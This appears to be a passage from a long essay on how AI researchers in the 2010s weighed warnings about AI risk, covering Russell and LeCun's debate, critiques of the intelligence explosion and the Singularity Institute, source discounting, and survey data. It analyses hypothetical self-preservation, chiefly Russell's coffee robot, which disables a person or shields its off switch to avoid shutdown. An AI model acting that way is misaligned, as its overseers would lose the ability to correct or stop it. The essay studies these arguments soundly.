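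Dafoe and Russell had warned Etzioni against this kind of confidence. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the prospect of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about the near future, but not that experts usually are. AI researchers could have answered with Herbert Simon's failed forecast of 1965. In 2015 the weakness of existing programs was a good reason to doubt that dangerous AI was a few years away, but it gave little reason for confidence about the next twenty-five years.

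### Intelligence without a will of its own

Etzioni's other main objection, which did not depend on dates, was that intelligence and autonomy are different things. In the 2014 article he wrote that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", and he compared expecting AI to pursue its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. In a later lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, he said that AlphaGo did not even know it had won. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that people confuse the two ideas because they know that prisoners released from jail, or teenagers left alone, may do things they previously had to refrain from, and they expect the same of machines.

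Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave an evolutionary version of the objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argued that animals want to survive because natural selection gave them that instinct, and that AI systems have not gone through natural selection. People assume that anything intelligent will want to dominate, they wrote, because intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate others. LeCun and Zador thought the urge to dominate had more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans, for example, are among the cleverest animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance.

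This is a good answer to *The Terminator* but a weaker one to the people who were giving the warning. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of MIRI, had written in 2014 that advanced AI probably wouldn't "wake up" or be malicious, and that the danger lay in how it would pursue its goal.

When LeCun shared the 2019 article online, Stuart Russell replied with a variant of Omohundro's chess robot, one whose only goal is to fetch coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. In Russell's example, a person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose the coffee is worth one point and the chance of being switched off is 1%. The robot's expected score is 0.99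 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan however small the chance of being switched off, even if the robot has no fear, hatred or ambition.

LeCun said he understood this perfectly well, but that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. He compared it to building cars without brakes. A safeguard does work in this example, because if the robot loses ten points for harming a person, pressing the button is worth −9 and the robot won't do it. Zador then pointed out that a very powerful robot could protect itself harmlessly, for instance by putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that researchers also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. The penalty for harming people doesn't prevent this, since the force field harms nobody and still raises the robot's expected score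 from 0.99 to 1. The designer would have to anticipate the force field and anything else the robot might try.

LeCun answered that people could correct objectives as problems appeared, as they already do with children and companies. Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks when it saw the results. Russell thought this proved his own point, because Facebook had first put the wrong objective into a system that billions of people used. Yoshua Bengio, trying to sum up, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

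By this stage LeCun had stopped relying on the claim that machines have no desires and was predicting that engineers would notice and fix bad objectives. That was reasonable given how engineers have treated cars and aeroplanes, but it assumes that they can still change the machine after discovering the mistake, which a robot that guards its off switch would try to prevent. Etzioni was also right about the programs that existed in 2015. AlphaGo chose moves on a board and had no representation of the people who could unplug it, so it could not have planned to stop them.

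### How long machines could keep improving

Many researchers also doubted the intelligence explosion. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, later made the case against it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), in much more detail than anyone had in 2015. He is willing to assume that machines could come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then improve quickly for long enough to leave people far behind.

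Thorstad begins with how much growth the idea requires. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that past growth is not enough. A 1960 model of world population, extended forwards, gave an infinite number of people by 2026, but population growth slowed down.

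His most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the semiconductor industry increased its research effort eighteen-fold.

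Suppose that machines need twelve months to double their own ability, and that machines with twice the ability do research twice as fast. If every doubling required the same amount of research, each would take half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. The table shows what happens if each doubling requires more research than the last.

| Doubling of ability | Months needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last | Months needed if each takes 3 times as much |
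|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9 | 18 |
| Third | 7 | 27 |
| Fourth | 5 | 41 |
| Fifth | 4 | 61 |

In the middle column, the machines double five times in about three years and keep speeding up. In the last column, the same five doublings take thirteen years, and the sixth would take more than seven. Ideas become harder to find in both columns, and the pace depends on whether that difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability to find them.

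Thorstad's figure for computer chips is less damaging than it looks. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over 43 years while chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If each doubling let machines do, say, 30% more research, progress would speed up.

Thorstad can reply that better hardware adds much less to intelligence than people assume. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks in which computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If doubling the hardware made machines just 10% better at research, the 14% increase in difficulty would outweigh the gain and progress would slow. However, his evidence depends on the choice of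 scale. Chess ratings are designed so that each 400-point increase multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, which makes linear growth in ratings exponential growth in the odds.

He also expects bottlenecks. If programmers can speed up only nine-tenths of a computation, the whole will never run more than ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and even a brilliant machine would have to wait for people or robots to build them. Physical limits also apply, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

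Chalmers had offered little evidence against any of this. He argued that a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. As Thorstad says, this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

AI systems have since begun to do some AI research, so the question is no longer purely theoretical. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, which is built on its Gemini language models, had sped up one of the computations used to train Gemini by 23%. This is evidence that AI can help improve AI, which a sceptic in 2015 could still regard as speculation. It also illustrates a bottleneck, because the rest of the training took as long as before and the total time fell by only 1%. One example isn't enough to tell which column of the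 table is closer to the truth. That would take a record of many improvements and how much research each one needed.

The best reply to Thorstad is that the danger doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser wrote in 2014 that neither he nor Bostrom thought AI improved exponentially in general, and that both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted to start safety work early because they thought it would take several decades. Thorstad accepts that people can argue for the risk without an explosion, but thinks they then have more to prove. If machines improve slowly, people have time to notice problems and respond, and one machine is less likely to get far ahead of the others. So a researcher who rejected the explosion had good reason to worry less, though not to stop worrying.

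### Nothing to run

For a machine-learning researcher in 2012 who accepted the whole argument and wanted to help, the obvious place to look was the Singularity Institute, then twelve years old. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) counts more than thirty research papers and dozens of original articles on LessWrong. It also says that the institute had spent its first twelve years largely on building a movement and would now turn to research.

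Few of the papers had been peer-reviewed. *Three new papers on AI risk*, a LessWrong post from 2012, lists five peer-reviewed publications for 2000 to 2011. Three were chapters by Yudkowsky in edited books, and the other two came from a single conference on artificial general intelligence. Eight more appeared in 2012, half of them by the institute's research associates, who were not staff. None of the thirteen appeared in a machine-learning journal or at one of the field's main conferences.

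This was partly deliberate. Another post, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, argues that journal articles take a lot of time and money, that reviewers dislike new ideas, and that articles on websites had received more attention. Website articles may have received more attention among LessWrong readers, but AI researchers learned about new work mainly from conferences and journals, so the institute was saving effort by avoiding the audience it most needed to convince.

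The Singularity Institute's supporters also saw gaps. Jaan Tallinn told GiveWell in 2011 that he would like more tools for making AI development safer, such as hidden "tripwires" that shut a system down if it behaves unexpectedly. The next year Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long criticism of the institute. Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing.

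A researcher who found the papers would have had trouble using them. Much of the early theory concerned an idealised agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. The agent works out the likely results of each action and picks the action with the highest expected number. The best-known example, AIXI, considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed. People can prove things about AIXI, but no real computer could run it.

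A researcher training an image classifier in 2012 showed a neural network a million labelled photographs, adjusted its millions of internal numbers a little after each batch to make the right labels more likely, and then tested it on new photographs. The finished network assigned labels and had no preferences about the state of the world, so a proof that an ideal agent would protect its utility function did not describe anything in it that the researcher could measure. The theory of ideal agents also provided no network to train, no data to train it on and no score that others could try to beat.

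Pei Wang of Temple University, who built general AI systems and was willing to talk to the institute, made a similar complaint. Muehlhauser and Wang disagreed in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012) about whether results for ideal agents apply to real ones. Wang said that almost everything Muehlhauser wrote about AIXI was irrelevant to his own system and to most other projects, because real systems never have enough knowledge or computing power. He also said that the goals of real systems would change with experience. He thought people would make AI safe mainly by educating it, much as they raise children, and that they would have to learn how by working with "baby AGIs".

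Muehlhauser replied that any advanced system would have a reason to keep its final goals, since keeping them would make it more likely to achieve them. He also said that most of the open problems did not require a working system. For example, people don't know how to state what they want, and philosophers and computer scientists could study that immediately. This was a fair answer to the claim that nobody could do anything, though it gave philosophers more to do than it gave people who trained networks.

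The best evidence that the mismatch was real comes from people who shared the institute's concern. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics for their opinions of five of MIRI's best recent results. Apart from one paper that a reviewer found impressive, they judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and about as much as a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built very powerful AI within twenty years using deep learning.

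Stigma can't easily explain that verdict, because all four advisers worried enough about AI to co-write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned parts of the worry into experiments on ordinary learning systems. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not the work was good, because they lacked the time to discuss it properly. Open Philanthropy admitted that its own judgment might be wrong. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $3 million over two years it had considered, then gave another $3.75 million the following year.

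The same review also contains evidence for the social explanation. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive, and had put some off safety research because they feared being associated with MIRI. A researcher in 2015 could easily have had both substantive and social reasons for staying away.

### False, premature, or somebody else's problem

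People who rejected warnings about AI risk in the 2010s could mean that the warnings were false, premature, or not their field's problem. They often switched between these objections without saying so.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, came close to calling the concern about AI risk false. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a 2015 collection of sceptical opinions, quotes him as saying that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic. But Muehlhauser had said much the same, so Littman's remark did not contradict the argument that Muehlhauser and Bostrom were making.

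Etzioni called the popular vision of AI "wrong" in 2014. Two years later, when *Scientific American* asked him why famous scientists were so worried, he said it was "absolutely" possible for AI to doom the human race over a thousand years. He just didn't want the subject to distract people from jobs and weapons. He was arguing that the worry was premature, as was Ng when he said nobody could yet do useful work on it.

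LeCun made all three objections in the 2019 discussion. He denied that there was a high risk of building an existential threat by accident. He said that until someone had the beginnings of a design for autonomous machines, people were "arguing about the sex of angels". He also said that Russell's examples were problems of law, economics and ethics, and had nothing to do with AI as such.

The most common of these objections was that the worry was premature. It had the best support in 2015, when programs were narrow and most researchers found nothing in the theory that they could test. It was also the objection most likely to become outdated. By September 2019 a program had passed an eighth-grade science test, so researchers who had called the worry premature because no program could do that needed a different reason.

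## The case that the culture was fair evidence against the claims

A third view of the early reception of AI risk is that researchers who ignored the Singularity Institute because of its culture were reasoning sensibly from the evidence they had, even if they never read Omohundro. The social and substantive explanations both assume that a researcher's opinion of an argument is separate from their opinion of the people making it. But nobody has time to check every alarming claim, so people often give a claim less weight because of who makes it, which is called source discounting. Physicists do this when they throw away letters from strangers who claim to have refuted Einstein. They are probably unfair to a few strangers, but they would get little done otherwise.

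### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell left an unusually full record of this kind of reasoning. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he said that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them. He still did not think the Singularity Institute was a good place to give money. He planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit, so he was evidently not embarrassed to be seen with the people there.

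In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, including three objections to its argument. He imagined that the institute had designed an extremely powerful AI with good goals, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof that it was safe. He thought there was still a more than 90% chance that switching it on would end in disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

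Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool calculates the best action and shows it to a person, who decides whether to take it. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but leaves the choice to the driver. An agent does the same calculation but carries out the action itself. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that advanced AI could too, and he complained that the institute assumed it would be an agent. Finally, he doubted that AI would jump suddenly from narrow programs to a machine that surpassed people at everything. He thought ordinary AI might first change the world so much that the institute's theories became useless, and he compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

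Karnofsky then turned from the argument to the people making it, who had few impressive endorsements. Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil supported the institute, but he could find no public statement in which either endorsed its specific views, and their Summit talks gave him the impression that they disagreed with it. The institute had passed up chances to test itself by achieving something outsiders would recognise, such as a successful commercial product. Its members also seemed to think they were unusually rational, without much to show for it. He had enjoyed the Sequences but did not think they proved unusual rationality, just as sensible essays about basketball would not prove that the writer could play.

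He thought this belief was especially harmful because, when the institute failed to persuade people, its members could easily decide that those people were less rational instead of re-examining the argument. A LessWrong reader did much the same two years later by attributing Etzioni's opinion to "motivated cognition".

Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, conceded in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that the institute's arguments were often vague and that its members, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He also listed the cause's resemblance to science fiction and apocalyptic religion among the institute's difficulties. He said that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that Russell and Norvig's textbook discussed its ideas. He thought commercial products would be a distraction, and that nobody can get quick feedback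 on a thirty-year forecast.

Muehlhauser conceded less about the argument itself. He wrote that even if the first six teams to develop very advanced AI were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent. He also denied that the case depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In his view, it was enough that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people wanted.

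Some of Karnofsky's complaints mattered only to a donor. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. The theft was a good reason to worry about the institute's management, but it has no bearing on whether an advanced AI would resist shutdown. Karnofsky was deciding where to send money, so weak arguments and bad management were both reasons not to donate. An AI researcher who only wanted to know whether the danger was real could ignore the bad management.

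Readers of Muehlhauser's reply also argued about the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. One objected that large consequences don't make a claim improbable, since global warming has very large consequences but follows from standard physics. Another suggested that people who quote the maxim sometimes mean "your large novel claim has set off my fraud risk detector", which would make it a request for evidence about the person making the claim.

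### What the experts' silence was worth

Karnofsky gave great weight to the lack of endorsements. He reasoned that a subject this important must have experts, that the institute's staff did not seem to be those experts, and that the real experts probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish. He guessed that the main counterargument was his own distinction between tools and agents, which friends in technical fields found intuitive.

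He was able to check this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he recalled learning that most of his friends' colleagues were uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. He had expected the field to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, because he thought its message was much like the institute's, only clearer. Instead he gathered that many of its points were new to AI researchers, and he saw no researchers use his argument about tools. He decided that no established field had the relevant expertise, so there had been no expert verdict to defer to.

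Silence is evidence against a claim only if the silent people have considered it. A patient should worry about a new drug if a hundred cardiologists have read its trials and none prescribes it, but not if none of them has heard of it. Judging by the answers to Alexander Kruel's letters, some AI researchers in 2011 had considered the claims about AI risk and others had not, and an outsider could not easily tell how many were in each group.

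Karnofsky did not conclude that judging arguments by their source is always a mistake. In a 2016 summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he wrote that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind and still sympathised with people who held his former views. He also continued to use sources as a guide. As he came to think better of the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, he became more inclined to assume that its arguments were carefully reasoned, which a sceptic could fairly call another shortcut.

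### How far a source should count

To illustrate how much the source of a warning should matter, suppose a reader receives two warnings and has not yet read either. The reader gives the one from a fringe group a 1% chance of being true and the one from the author of a standard textbook a 10% chance.

Both warnings contain the same argument, which is ten times more likely to appear in a true warning than in a false one. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 warnings from fringe groups are true. If all 10 contain an argument this good, so do 99 of the 990 false ones. Of these 109 warnings, 10 are true, so the argument raises the chance that the fringe group's warning is true from 1% to about 9%. Suppose also that 100 of every 1,000 warnings from textbook authors are true. If all 100 contain an equally good argument, so do 90 of the 900 false ones, and the chance rises from 10% to 100 in 190, or about 53%.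 The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an argument that is a thousand times more likely to appear in a true warning.

| Source (invented numbers) | Before reading | Argument 10 times likelier if true | Argument 1,000 times likelier if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fringe group | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| Textbook author | 10% | 53% | 99% |

The source of a warning matters less as the argument for it becomes more decisive. With the weaker argument, whether the reader thinks the warning is more likely true than false depends on who sent it, but the reader should believe the stronger one regardless of the sender.

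The genetic fallacy is the error of judging whether a belief is true solely by where it came from. In this example, a reader commits it by giving the fringe group's warning a 0% chance of being true. None of the 1,000 imagined warnings is then true, so no argument can raise the figure. A reader who starts at 1% discounts the source, but a good enough argument can still persuade them.

In 2012 the case for AI risk was closer to a weak argument than a strong one. It was logical, but it depended on how machines that did not yet exist would behave, which nobody could test. People could therefore reasonably give a lot of weight to who was making the argument when deciding whether to believe it.

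Readers also can't always tell a decisive argument from one that only sounds decisive. If a fringe group is so persuasive that half of its false warnings come with an argument as convincing as those for its true ones, reading such an argument raises the chance that the warning is true from 1% to only about 2%. Yudkowsky's AI-box games look unhelpful here because they also showed that he could talk people into something they had resolved not to do.

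The starting figure should depend partly on the group's record, and in 2012 the institute's record was not impressive. The target date of 2010 in Yudkowsky's "Plan to Singularity" had passed without a singularity. Supporters now cite the record too, as in the Effective Altruism Forum post *The AI people have been right a lot*. A long-time sceptic replied there that films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had already spread the idea of dangerous superintelligence, and that there was no clear evidence the movement had changed the course of AI for the better. The doubt about influence is fair, but a group with little influence can still make good predictions.

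Even a low probability of disaster is no reason to dismiss a warning, since nobody would board an aeroplane with a 9% chance of crashing. Some of the institute's supporters went much further and told Karnofsky that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this, as did Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar. If the argument worked, anyone could demand money by describing a large enough disaster. But a researcher who sincerely thought the warning had a few per cent chance of being right had good reason to want somebody to look into it.

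### Doom and salvation

Critics who thought the culture justified giving its claims a low initial probability often compared it to a religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, describes the early Christian hope that God would overthrow the oppressors, create a perfect new world and resurrect the righteous in glorified bodies. Transhumanists also hope to leave suffering and death behind, in improved bodies or as software. In Geraci's account, technology or evolution takes the place of God.

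The anthropologist Beth Singler found this pattern at a transhumanist conference in Britain, which she took as an example of "existential hope", and on LessWrong, which she took as an example of "existential despair". Her main evidence of despair is an argument posted in 2010 by a LessWrong member called Roko. He suggested that a future superintelligence devoted to human flourishing might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had psychologically harmed some readers, and he banned the subject, which probably helped make the argument famous. Some members saw its likeness to hell and to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have so much to lose if he exists.

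Most of these people would have rejected the comparison. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views. When Singler suggested at the conference that the search for an ultimate ethical truth sounded like talk about a god, people strongly denied it. Critics can reply that the members' opinion of themselves hardly matters. People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time, which is a reason to doubt another group with a similar story.

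The comparison is reasonable evidence against the hopeful predictions. People don't want to die, so they are inclined to believe a technology will save them whether or not it is coming, and Kurzweil's dates fall within a long human lifetime. But a wish to live forever doesn't explain why someone would think superintelligence will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky founded the institute to build the machine he later feared, and people are usually more believable when they say something that spoils their own hopes. However, being among the few who understand a danger makes people important, and the institute raised money to deal with this one. Its motives therefore don't clearly count for or against the warning.

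A story of doom and salvation can be true. Scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons warned that civilisation might end in fire and said people could save it by changing their ways. The story would have had the same form whether or not it was true, so listeners had to look at the bombs and missiles to decide whether to believe it. Singler studied how hope and fear lead people to act, and did not try to settle whether superintelligence is dangerous.

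Contempt for the culture may make critics careless about the argument. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) connects ideas about superintelligence and the singularity with magical thinking and infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality. Grba then argues against Bostrom that software built to pursue a fixed goal would not make domination its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom, like Omohundro, treated control as a means to whatever goal the machine already had.

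### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres named this culture TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were libertarian transhumanists who founded an institute in 1988. Modern cosmists want to spread intelligence through space and merge with machines. Longtermists think that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

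Gebru and Torres asked why building artificial general intelligence had become a dominant goal in AI. They trace the values behind this goal to Anglo-American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute outlines the history. First-wave eugenics began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. A second wave followed in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and biotechnology offered new ways to alter people.

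Gebru and Torres place modern transhumanism in this second wave, in which individuals choose to enhance themselves without state coercion. They also point to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about transhumanism in 1957 and, according to Globaia, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argued that AI's boosters and its doomers both come from these movements. According to an encyclopedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, Gebru and Torres also claim that the movements' members can use the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects.

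The history is relevant to only some of the claims. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and scientists who despise his eugenics still use it because they can check that it works. Whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist shutdown similarly depends on the machine, not on Huxley's politics.

Values are different, because nobody can check them by experiment. Grba complains that Bostrom's idea of existential risk covers a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as well as a nuclear holocaust. By that standard, a fair and lasting society that stopped developing technology would be a disaster. Earlier reformers also ranked human lives by intelligence, and anyone who knows this has good reason to examine this part of the definition closely. But people with almost any values would want to prevent machines from killing everyone.

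Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers make safety a priority and build well-defined systems for limited purposes. Karnofsky made a similar argument in 2012 for building tools rather than agents. Someone could accept Gebru and Torres's whole account of where the goal of general AI came from and still think that reaching it might be catastrophic.

Critics of the thesis object that it lumps opponents together. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, complained that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as a single movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The "bundle" includes Kurzweil, who looks forward to superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who has called for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. Gebru and Torres can rightly answer that people with common origins often quarrel,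 but this answer weakens the thesis as a reason to distrust the warning. If people with the same origins can expect either paradise or extinction, an outsider learns little about which of them is right by knowing where they came from.

The thesis also came too late to explain why AI researchers discounted the warning in 2010, though it is a case for discounting it now.

### The community and its literature

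A group's habits can be better evidence than its origins. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that the AI safety community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They describe an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and follows safety research on the same forums that first drew them in. They also stress the large sums that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed to these causes in 2022, before his company went bankrupt.

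If they are right, an outsider should be careful about counting endorsements. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an informed person is twice as likely to endorse a warning if it is true as if it is false. Endorsements from ten people who formed their opinions independently are then about a thousand times as likely if the warning is true, which is enough to raise a 1% chance to 91%. If all ten got the opinion from the same book, their endorsements count for little more than one, which would raise the chance to only about 2%. Most real groups are somewhere in between. The same reasoning applies to sceptics. Researchers who dismissed the warning only because their colleagues had dismissed it add nothing to the evidence against it.

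Members of most academic fields also share teachers, journals and funders. A field is better protected against shared mistakes when outsiders test its results, and AI safety may still have too little of this testing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

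Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. One person coded this very small sample, and Navaie thinks independent checks are also limited in mainstream AI research. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations in some detail, which fits poorly with Karnofsky's picture of people too sure of their reasoning.

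In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic writing on the subject. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search returned 233 results, and 81 papers remained after they removed duplicates and articles that were not mainly about the subject. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

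The review found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and little attention to the companies, infrastructure and politics that any future AI would depend on. A considerable share of the papers linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states. One predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Ng and LeCun had objected to such ideas for years, and the review suggests that some people did hold them.

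But the review is a poor guide to the best version of the warning. Bareis and colleagues left out books and blogs, including *Superintelligence* and the Sequences, although they cite an earlier review that found such publications dominated the debate. The strongest argument also doesn't depend on machines being conscious, as Muehlhauser explained in 2014. If most papers on a subject are bad, a reader has reason to expect the next one to be bad, but the best one may still be right.

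Bareis and colleagues also give some support to the complaint about lumping. They list Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, the investor Marc Andreessen, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord together as coming from the longtermist movement. They credit Thiel's and Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance with helping bring existential risk into American policymaking. Yet in a 2023 manifesto Andreessen named "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. A critic who discounts the warning because Andreessen believes in it is mistaken about his views.

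### A warning older than the culture

Defenders of the warning can also note that respectable scientists made it first. Turing did so in 1951, long before extropians, the Singularity Institute or LessWrong existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Wiener's 1960 essay, where he wrote that the catastrophe of machine dominance came nearer as machines worked at "a higher and higher psychological level". Wiener's and Good's arguments don't depend on Huxley's essay on transhumanism, although it is slightly older than theirs.

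Turing and Wiener came to fear AI without belonging to any movement that longed for immortality, which is a strong reply to anyone who says the fear is only a by-product of that longing. Their example gives less support to the institute's particular claims, because neither they nor Good worked out a theory of Friendly AI. Good was also more eager than afraid, and he opened his 1965 article by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

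Still, a researcher who learned this history should have raised their starting figure. In the invented example, the fringe group and the textbook author sent the same argument. Something similar had happened by 2010, since people could find the worry on LessWrong, in Wiener's essay, or in Russell and Norvig's textbook. Someone who had seen it only on LessWrong had a fair reason to set it aside at first, but before telling reporters or students that there was nothing in it, they should have looked further, and the standard textbook was an easy place to start.

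## What surveys show about researchers' reasons

If AI researchers rejected the warning mainly because of who gave it, they should like the same argument much better when a respected colleague makes it in neutral words. If they rejected it because they found it weak or premature, the author and wording should matter little, and their objections on a confidential form should be much the same as those Ng and Etzioni gave in interviews. An effect of authorship wouldn't be enough to prove stigma, because a respected name would also sway someone who sensibly discounts unreliable sources.

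The most useful surveys date from 2016 or later, after Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* and Musk had funded safety research. The answers therefore show what researchers thought once the subject was becoming respectable, and are only indirect evidence of what they would have thought in 2010.

### Russell's argument without the Singularity

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and four colleagues surveyed people who had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, two of the main meetings in machine learning. Grace was at AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted (21%) replied. The team left the subject out of the invitation to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about it, and kept the answers confidential.

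This group was more typical of the field than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, many of whom came from meetings on general AI. Half of the group had careers of six years or less, so they entered the field after Yudkowsky started LessWrong. Authors who didn't reply had more citations on average and had spent about two and a half years longer in the field. The survey is therefore weaker evidence about the senior researchers who ignored the Singularity Institute in its early years.

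Each respondent answered a random selection of the questions. One question quoted an argument from a 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, whom it named. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the wording. Russell says the main concern is not "spooky emergent consciousness" but a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions. He then makes the familiar argument that a capable system with incomplete goals will protect itself and gather resources.

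He then puts the point mathematically. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a system that runs a farm only to maximize the harvest might drain the local river, because the water level isn't part of its objective.

The survey used an argument from a respected computer scientist, written in his profession's language. Scott Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, called it basically the standard argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, put in a "very normal-sounding and non-threatening way". It doesn't mention a singularity, immortality or human extinction, so the survey comes fairly close to testing whether researchers dismissed the concern because of its cultural associations.

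| Does this argument point at an important problem? | Share | How valuable is it to work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Yes, very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
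| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

Seventy per cent of the researchers surveyed thought Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem. That is a much better reception than the mockery Krueger remembers from a few years earlier, and it is what we would expect if the social explanation were right. But nobody showed a similar group the argument in Yudkowsky's words or under his name, so we can't rule out that researchers would have responded the same way to any clear statement of it.

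The other half of the table fits the substantive explanation better, since 63 per cent of respondents thought the problem was less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Ng had taken much the same view in 2015.

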